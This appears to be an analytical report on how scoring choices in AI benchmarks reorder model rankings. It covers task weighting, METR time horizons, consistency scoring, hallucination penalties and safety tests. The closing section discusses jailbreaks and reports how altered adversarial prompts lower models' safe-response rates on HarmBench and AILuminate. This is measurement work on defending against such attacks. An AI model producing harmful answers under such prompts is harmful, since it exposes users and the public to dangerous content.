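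Diversity and sensitivity to these changes correlated at 0.96. On GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, the search could reverse the order of 11 per cent of model pairs. On the top 100 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a diversity of 0.82, it could reverse 54 per cent. These are worst cases, because the search could cut a task to as little as 1 per cent of its original weight. When every task had to keep at least half its weight, the search could still reverse 13 per cent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

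For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added the weaker ones that most disturbed their order. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, though having to fill in missing scores to measure diversity may have weakened it. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the list.

When a benchmark averages scores, some trade-off between varied tasks and stable rankings is inevitable. If the models finish in the same order on every task, no weights can change the overall ranking. Weights can matter when the order differs between tasks, but how much they matter also depends on the size of the leads, since a large lead can survive reweighting. Zhang and Hardt found that none of the existing benchmarks clearly escaped the trade-off. All of them fell near the straight line between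 a benchmark of identical tasks and one of random scores, or on the worse side of it.

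## How reliably a model must succeed: METR's time horizons and Humanity's First Exam

Someone who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised needs to know how reliably it succeeds on a given kind of task, and the ranking of two systems can depend on the success rate required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, and in 2025 at least two models ranked differently at the two rates. Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions from Google, gives full credit only if a model answers four versions of a question correctly on repeated tries. This rule makes the gaps between models much wider but hardly changes their order.

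### From human time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50 per cent time horizon* as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate, often from an expert. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

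METR next fits a curve to each model's results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note, which one can rewrite as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Setting P to 80 per cent and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon:

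h / 4^(1/β)

The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. To stop large families from dominating, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares this with two simpler rules. Weighting all tasks equally would make that family count 16 times as much as a single unrelated task, which suits someone who wants to predict success on a random task from the suite. Weighting all families equally would make it count the same as a single unrelated task, which suits someone interested in a random family. METR found that dropping the family weights changed the horizons by less than 10 per cent, so the weights could reorder only models whose horizons were already close.

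### Leading at 50 per cent and trailing at 80

Two invented systems show how the required success rate can reverse a ranking:

| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% horizon | 240 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 45 minutes |

E's success rate falls more slowly than F's as tasks get longer. The two curves cross at tasks of about 117 minutes, where both systems succeed 61 per cent of the time. F is better on shorter tasks and E on longer ones, so F has the longer horizon for any required success rate above 61 per cent, and E for any rate below it.

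In METR's figures from August 2025, Grok 4 ranked above o3 at 50 per cent reliability but below it at 80 per cent. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, Grok 4's 50 per cent horizon was 110 minutes and o3's was 92. At 80 per cent, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest horizon before GPT-5, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4's must have been shorter. The order at 50 per cent was uncertain, because METR's intervals ran from 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and from 48 to 165 for o3.

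Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much larger lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (2026) lists their 50 per cent horizons on the original tasks as 289 minutes (95 per cent interval 110 to 1,268) and 173 minutes (81 to 411). Even this lead could easily reverse at 80 per cent. GPT-5's horizon fell from 137 minutes at 50 per cent to 25 minutes at 80 per cent, a factor of 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months after Opus 4.5, had an unusually flat curve, and its horizon fell by a factor of about 10. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had GPT-5's slope and Opus 4.5 had Opus 4.6's, their 80 per cent horizons would be about 32 and 28 minutes. Because these slopes come from related models, the calculation shows only that a reversal is plausible.

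The two models' intervals overlap widely, but as with the Epoch index, the overlap doesn't settle which model is better, because an unusually easy selection of tasks would have raised both horizons. METR calculates each model's interval separately, by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts. Resampling the tasks for both models together would better show how secure the lead was.

### How much the slopes can be trusted

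The slope depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute or two. When the model does fail some, the fitted curve flattens, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

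So a model can do at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, and still have a shorter 50 per cent horizon, because each model has its own slope. This cannot happen with a weighted sum.

Giving all models the same slope solves the problem. The curve is then a form of the Rasch model, so if all the models attempted the same tasks, ranking them by horizon gives the same order as ranking them by weighted success rate. The human times convert the results into minutes but don't affect the order. The order is also the same at 50 and 80 per cent, because raising the threshold shrinks every model's horizon by the same factor.

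A common slope also predicts better than separate slopes. METR compared about a dozen methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the common slope did best. Using data from 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian also found that it did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that METR's data are too noisy to measure differences in slope usefully, though it doesn't prove that all models have the same slope. Reversals between the 50 and 80 per cent rankings therefore deserve some scepticism. A common slope also changes the horizons themselves, cutting Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8 and raising its 80 per cent horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95.

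Human time can also be a poor measure of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty from the models' own results, they found that it hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80 per cent horizons of 2025 mostly fell in this 2-to-30-minute range. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the later records were 20 and 25 minutes. Differences of five minutes in this range are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

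Many users would want a success rate well above 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because faulty tasks and choices of method would affect the result even more. For example, Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, but its fitted curve implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds. A few failures on trivial tasks largely determine that figure.

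### What a new mix of tasks changed

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and it raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR gives both estimates of the 50 per cent horizon for seven models:

| | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
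| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

None of the seven models changed rank, but the gaps between them changed a lot. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and less to new testing software.

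A few tasks can greatly change a single model's time horizon. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15 per cent of the suite, most 50 per cent horizons moved by no more than 10 per cent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that the model was particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, so the result probably reflects a real strength that the suite happened to test.

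The human times are also uncertain, and METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models similarly hardly changes their ranking.

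By early 2026 the suite was becoming too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit to its abilities.

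*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on those that required judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. The share of tasks that require judgement is another weighting decision, and it could change how models rank if some are relatively better at judgement than at coding.

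### Succeeding on every try

A model's chance of success on individual tasks at its 50 per cent horizon can be well above or below 50 per cent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures. If the chance of success had depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

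*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about consistency across repeated tries. The test has 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details but test the same skill. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question.

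Their strictest score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. They estimate it from six attempts at each question. If one of the six attempts failed, the chance that four drawn at random would all be correct is 1/3. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so one failure in 24 attempts cuts it from 100 per cent to 33 per cent.

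A second failure on another question in the same family lowers the score only from 33 to 11 per cent. The rule therefore penalises failures spread across many families much more than failures concentrated in a few. Suppose two models each fail 72 of the 3,264 attempts, for an accuracy of 97.8 per cent. If one always fails the same 12 questions, each in a different family, it scores 91 per cent under the strict rule. If the other fails once in each of 72 families, it scores 65 per cent.

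### Whether the order changes

The table shows the six models with the highest strict scores, along with Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks twelfth:

| | One try | At least one of four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
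| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |

The first five average 85.8 per cent under the strict rule. Moving from one try to 16 puts Gemini 4 Carbon above GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon above GPT-6.1 Terra. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra also swap places, but the published failure rates imply that GPT-6 Astra got only one more attempt right than Gemini 4 Neon, out of 3,264. No other pair among the 153 changes order, so Kendall's tau is 0.96. All three reversals are well within the margins of error.

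The strict rule does separate the models better. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon grows more than fivefold, from 2.2 points to 11.9. The gap's margin of error grows only about three and a half times, assuming the two scores are independent.

In the middle column, where a model needs to succeed only once in four tries, GPT-6.2 Sol comes first and GPT-6.2 Astra drops to third or fourth. Astra's score hardly improves with extra tries because it tends to fail the same questions every time, whereas Sol often succeeds on another attempt. Someone who can check the answers and try again might slightly prefer Sol, but others would prefer Astra. The half-point gap is too small to be sure that Sol is better when retries are allowed.

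Under the strict rule, Astra would stay first however the test's four categories were weighted, because it has the highest score in each, though it shares the lead in one. Different weights can change the order of lower-ranked models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 overall by 68.9 per cent to 67.6 but trails it by 7.8 points on vision, which makes up 37.5 per cent of the families. Sonnet would overtake it if vision counted for more than about 46 per cent.

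The amount of reasoning changes the order more than the scoring rule does. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score falls to 74.3 per cent while Gemini 4 Neon's stays near its usual level, at 86.8. Neon then leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 12.5 points instead of trailing it by 6.6. (This isn't a rank reversal in the strict sense, since the models gave new answers.)

### Ceilings and floors

Kelly and colleagues are partly right to argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling of a model's ability and hide its floor. Two models that score 97.3 and 95.6 per cent will probably seem interchangeable to a reader, but under the strict rule one scores 86.9 and the other 80.5. The difference matters for an automated process that fails if any step goes wrong.

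But a score from one try is an average, and in these results it ranks the models almost exactly as the strict score does. Ordinary scoring therefore largely preserves the ranking by reliability but hides how much small error rates lower the strict score. Estimating the strict score from the average can also make the effect of those errors look too severe. If every attempt had failed independently at the same rate, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy of 95.6 per cent would have produced a strict score of about 49. Its actual strict score was 80.5 because its failures were clustered in fewer families.

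The researchers also conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly all of them solve every family at least once. This is a lenient test of ability, since a model needs only one correct answer in 16 tries, and it can come from the easiest of the four questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in the strict scores comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts. In one family, 15 models failed the same variant, probably because it was harder for them, while the other three caused few problems. The gap between the lenient and strict scores therefore reflects both inconsistency and a real lack of ability.

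There is no human result to compare with the strict scores, because nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat the test. Four people tried each original question once, without tools, and answered 90.8 per cent of those in the final test correctly, which is less than the best models score on one try. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of the same four people solved. A person with a 90.8 per cent chance of success on each independent try would get 16 out of 16 only about 21 per cent of the time. Real people would probably do better, since they tend to repeat their successes.

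### Choosing questions that models had failed

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries. For variants, they added two newer models to the panel and applied the same rule. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, and a strict score of 80 per cent is a poor guide to how often a model fails at everyday requests.

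This filter affects the models' ranking less than their scores. Adding questions that every model always answers correctly, even whole families of them, would raise all the scores and narrow the gaps, but it couldn't reverse the order of two models. The filter is also fairly mild, because a question needed only one failure in 20 attempts by the original panel to be included. A question with a 5 per cent chance of failure on each attempt would get in 64 per cent of the time. Some questions must have got in only because the panel was unlucky, which doesn't disadvantage models released later.

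Shared weaknesses are a more serious concern. Three of the seven panel models came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the test contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This is consistent with OpenAI's models taking first, second and fourth place while Anthropic's best came ninth. But Google had as many models on the panel as Anthropic, and its new models still took third, fifth and seventh, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

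In defence of the test, Kelly and colleagues note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, and that models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants. The first point rules out direct selection against those 16 models, but not against weaknesses they inherited. The second doesn't address the bias, because the originals and the variants had to pass the same kind of filter. A better check would be to rank the models separately on the questions that GPT-5.5 had failed and on those that only the Google or Anthropic models had failed. If OpenAI's lead disappeared on the first set, the choice of panel would be a likely reason for the lead.

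## Honesty: the price of a wrong answer in AA-Omniscience

Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, but a wrong answer can be much worse for someone who acts on it. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, therefore deducts points for wrong answers but not for declined ones. This puts Gemini 4 Carbon eight points above Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

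### What the test records

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Models can't search for the answer, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades each reply. On a question about the energy content of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and 28.0 is wrong. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

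If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones.

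The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. A model with 65 per cent accuracy and a 50 per cent hallucination rate gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 35 per cent, or about 17 per cent of all questions.

None of these measures distinguishes a bluff from an honest mistake. If a model learned a wrong date from its training data, the test scores that date the same as one the model invented. The scores show how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, which is only part of honesty.

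### When guessing pays

Suppose that two invented models answer 100 questions. The guesser gets 60 right and 36 wrong and declines 4. The cautious model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. The guesser leads on accuracy, 60 to 50, but the cautious model has the higher net score, 40 to 24. If each wrong answer costs k points, the two are level when

60 − 36k = 50 − 10k

which gives k = 10/26, or about 0.38. The break-even penalty is the guesser's extra correct answers divided by its extra wrong ones. If a model has more correct answers and no more wrong ones, no penalty can put it behind.

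The penalty also determines when a model should answer at all. An answer with a probability P of being correct earns P − k(1 − P) points on average, and declining earns nothing, so answering pays only if

P > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent sure. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75 and 90 per cent. (The guessing parameter in item response theory discounts lucky answers, but it gives a model no reason to decline.)

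Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that accuracy-only scoring helps to explain why models keep inventing facts. In Jackson and colleagues' summary of the argument, most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. The incentive exists, but it is harder to establish how much of the problem it causes, because a model may also guess when it can't detect gaps in its knowledge.

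Two OpenAI models show that the tendency to guess can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92 per cent, despite a prompt instructing it to decline when unsure. Artificial Analysis found that the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, cut the rate to 51 per cent and raised accuracy by four points. A model can therefore invent fewer answers without losing knowledge, but the improvement doesn't show whether benchmark scoring had caused the guessing. Other tests still encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, for example, gives no credit for either a wrong answer or a declined one.

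### Three measures and three leaders

Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Soon after Gemini 4 Carbon's release at the end of that month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the leader on accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate and Carbon on net score. The table also includes Claude Opus 5.5, which was second on net score. Some of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the formulas, so they are approximate.

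| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon swap places when the penalty for wrong answers changes, even though their answers stay the same, so this is a rank reversal in the strict sense. Fable 5.1's share of correct answers is 10 percentage points higher than Carbon's, and its share of wrong answers is about 17 points higher, so the two tie when a wrong answer loses about 0.57 of the credit given for a correct one. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, because each has a standard error below two points.

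Argon overtakes Carbon as the leader when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 4 points, although rounding makes that figure uncertain. In terms of confidence, Fable 5.1 is the best of the four for someone who wants any answer that is at least 36 per cent likely to be right, and Argon is best for someone who wants only answers that are at least 80 per cent likely to be right. Carbon is best for thresholds in between. These calculations assume that the models would give the same answers under any penalty, but a model told that a wrong answer loses four points might decline to answer more often.

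By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59 per cent, so it would need about 71 per cent accuracy to match Carbon's net score.

The original test produced a similar reversal in 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36 per cent accuracy. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81 per cent lowered its net score to about −10. But high accuracy can outweigh the penalty. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, despite a high hallucination rate, because its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's.

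### Ten per cent for accuracy, five for not hallucinating

The Intelligence Index uses two parts of AA-Omniscience instead of the net score. Accuracy is weighted at 10 per cent and non-hallucination, which is 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate, at 5 per cent. Non-hallucination can still affect the index more. Among the four models in the table, accuracy varies by 20 percentage points, which makes a difference of 2 points on the index, while hallucination rates vary by 65 percentage points, which makes a difference of more than 3.

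The 5 per cent weight on non-hallucination probably decided first place in late October, when Carbon led Opus 5.5 by 59 to 58. If that weight had gone to accuracy, raising it from 10 to 15 per cent, Opus 5.5 would have led by about 1.3 points. If accuracy had counted for 5 per cent and non-hallucination for 10, Carbon would have led by about 3.3 points.

Reversing the shares would not change November's leader. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 on the index, three points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. The reversal changes a model's total by 5 per cent of the difference between its non-hallucination and its accuracy. If GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is about 70 per cent, it would lose roughly 1.5 points. Fable 5.2 would have to lose 4.5 to fall behind it, so its accuracy would have to exceed its non-hallucination by about 90 percentage points. Even a model that answered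 95 per cent of the questions correctly would have a gap that large only if it guessed at nearly all the rest. Carbon, then on 60, would gain about 1.5 points and probably take second place from GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two-part formula can also lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose that Fable 5.1 correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, equal to 1 per cent of all questions, and its other answers stayed the same. Its accuracy would rise from 68 to 69 per cent, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 69 to 71 per cent, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. That would subtract 0.11 points, so the index would fall very slightly. The net score doesn't have this problem, because it divides wrong answers by all the questions.

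The two formulas can also score a real improvement differently. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 per cent to 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 per cent to 63.6). These effects cancelled out in the net score, but at the current index weights Fable 5.1 would have been about 0.3 points behind.

### How difficulty changes the hallucination rate

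Hard questions give a model more occasions to decline or to invent an answer, so they dominate the hallucination rate. How much they dominate it depends on how many of them the model fails. As a result, a model can have a lower hallucination rate on every difficulty tier and a higher one overall. Here are two invented models on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
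|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J, easy | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| Model J, hard | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| Model J, overall | 60% | 18% | 22% | 45% |
| Model K, easy | 90% | 7% | 3% | 70% |
| Model K, hard | 80% | 7% | 13% | 35% |
| Model K, overall | 85% | 7% | 8% | 47% |

K gives fewer wrong answers than J on both tiers but has a higher overall hallucination rate, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Both models decline to answer more often when a question is hard, and hard questions make up seven eighths of J's failures but only two thirds of K's.

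The mix of questions also affects a single model's hallucination rate. If 80 per cent of the questions were easy, J would answer 12 per cent of all questions wrongly instead of 18, yet its hallucination rate would rise from 45 to 55 per cent. A model's hallucination rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another test or in ordinary use.

Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Dropping questions that a model always answers correctly lowers its accuracy and usually its net score, but doesn't change its hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, according to Artificial Analysis.

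The removal of easy questions therefore can't explain the drop in Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15 per cent on the old questions and 4 per cent on the new ones, while accuracy fell only from 50 to 48 per cent. The new version also added questions and corrected faulty ones. A wrong answer key raises a cautious model's hallucination rate by a larger proportion, because that model makes few other errors. But corrections should also have noticeably lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate, which only fell from 51 to 50 per cent.

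### Declining too much

A model can also avoid errors by answering very few questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that declining every question would give a model a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that this was rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. The best net scores are now around 50, so declining everything would no longer place a model near the top.

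A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, even if it knows little. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26 per cent but answered just 16 per cent of the questions correctly. In the Intelligence Index, a model that declined every question would receive the full 5 points for non-hallucination. Fable 5.1, which answers two thirds of the questions correctly, gets only about 8.4 points for accuracy and non-hallucination combined.

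### What a wrong answer costs the user

Jackson and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 to match the reward for a correct one. This simple choice affects the ranking. Fable 5.1 and Argon tie at 46 with this penalty, and any other value would separate them.

The right penalty depends on what happens after a mistake. A programmer who runs every suggestion through automated tests loses little when one fails, so a penalty near zero makes sense, and Fable 5.1 would rank first of the four models. Someone looking up a drug dose might want a penalty far above 4, which would favour Argon. Because Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and hallucination rates separately, readers can work out the ranking for their own penalty.

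Declining to answer can also be worth more than zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool. If a search finds the right answer to 80 per cent of the questions a model declines, and takes negligible time and money, declining is worth 0.8 points. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should then answer from memory only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. If partial answers count as declined, the totals would be about 86 for Argon, 83 for Carbon and 54 for Fable 5.1. Argon, which answers the fewest questions correctly from memory, would come first if more than about 60 to 65 per cent of searches succeeded.

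## Safety scores: averages, worst categories and adversarial prompts

A safety test gives an AI system prompts that could lead to harmful answers and counts how often they do. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful. Adversarial prompts are written to get around the system's safeguards, an attempt researchers call a *jailbreak*. The share of adversarial prompts in a test can determine which of two systems looks safer.

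Suppose that model A gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 30 per cent of adversarial ones, while model B does so for 1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 5 per cent of adversarial ones. On ordinary prompts, A's rate is a tenth of B's, a lead of 0.9 points, but on adversarial prompts A trails by 25 points. By the break-even formula, the two tie when adversarial prompts make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 25), or about 3.5 per cent, of the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, 35 adversarial ones would put B ahead.

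The right share depends on who will use the system. An internal office tool may face hardly any attacks, while a public chatbot will attract people who look for its weaknesses. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently, ten adversarial prompts will get at least one harmful answer from A 97 per cent of the time and from B 40 per cent of the time. After 50 attempts, B's figure rises to 92 per cent, so its large safety advantage against casual attackers nearly disappears against persistent ones.

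### How AILuminate and HELM Safety combine hazards

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops benchmarks. The official version has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. The score is the share of all responses that violate a written standard, so each category has a twelfth of the weight. Half of the prompts imitate naive users, and half imitate users who know a little about safeguards and may give a misleading reason for asking, but none imitate expert attackers.

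AILuminate converts the score into one of five grades. A system is Excellent if no more than 0.1 per cent of its responses contain violations. The other grades depend on a reference score from the two best small open models. A system is Good, for example, if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. Dividing every overall score by the same reference can't change the order of the systems.

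The grades for separate hazards are harder to compare, because each hazard has its own reference score. Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 1 per cent of the prompts on one hazard and 10 per cent on another. A system with 4 and 12 per cent would get Poor on the first and Good on the second, although it gives violating answers three times as often on the second. Grades can also differ between languages. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded Gemma 2 9b, a small model from 2024, Very Good in English, but MLCommons graded it only Good in French. A different reference score could explain some or all of that difference.

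HELM Safety, one of Stanford's HELM leaderboards, averages whole benchmarks instead of hazards. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, chose five:

- BBQ, on social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests, with plainly harmful requests
- HarmBench, on a wider range of harmful requests
- Anthropic Red Team, with prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers
- XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous

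Each benchmark has 20 per cent of the weight in the leaderboard, whatever its size. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*, the leaderboard uses 100 prompts from the first benchmark and 995 from the second. One SimpleSafetyTests prompt therefore counts about ten times as much as one from Anthropic Red Team.

HELM Safety assigns no fixed weights to individual hazards. Four of its five benchmarks cover violence and only two cover fraud, so violence probably counts for more. Stanford AIMS lists SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest as saturated, so their effective weight among the leading systems is probably well below their combined nominal weight of 60 per cent.

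### What happens under attack

Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, once with the original prompts and once with versions that a program had altered to get past safeguards. The models are from 2024 and earlier, but they provide a real example of the reversal between A and B. Higher scores are safer:

| | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
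| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |

Claude 3 Haiku leads GPT-4o mini by 0.064 on the original prompts and trails it by 0.140 on the altered ones. GPT-4o mini therefore scores higher on safety overall when altered prompts make up more than about 31 per cent of the test. Among all nine models, 7 of the 36 pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.61. Some of these changes are surely noise. Llama 3 8B, for example, overtakes Haiku by only 0.005.

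*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for 39 open-weight systems. It applied a range of publicly known attack techniques to each of 1,200 AILuminate prompts. An AI judge assessed the answers to the original and altered prompts by the same standard. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.9 to 60.1 per cent.

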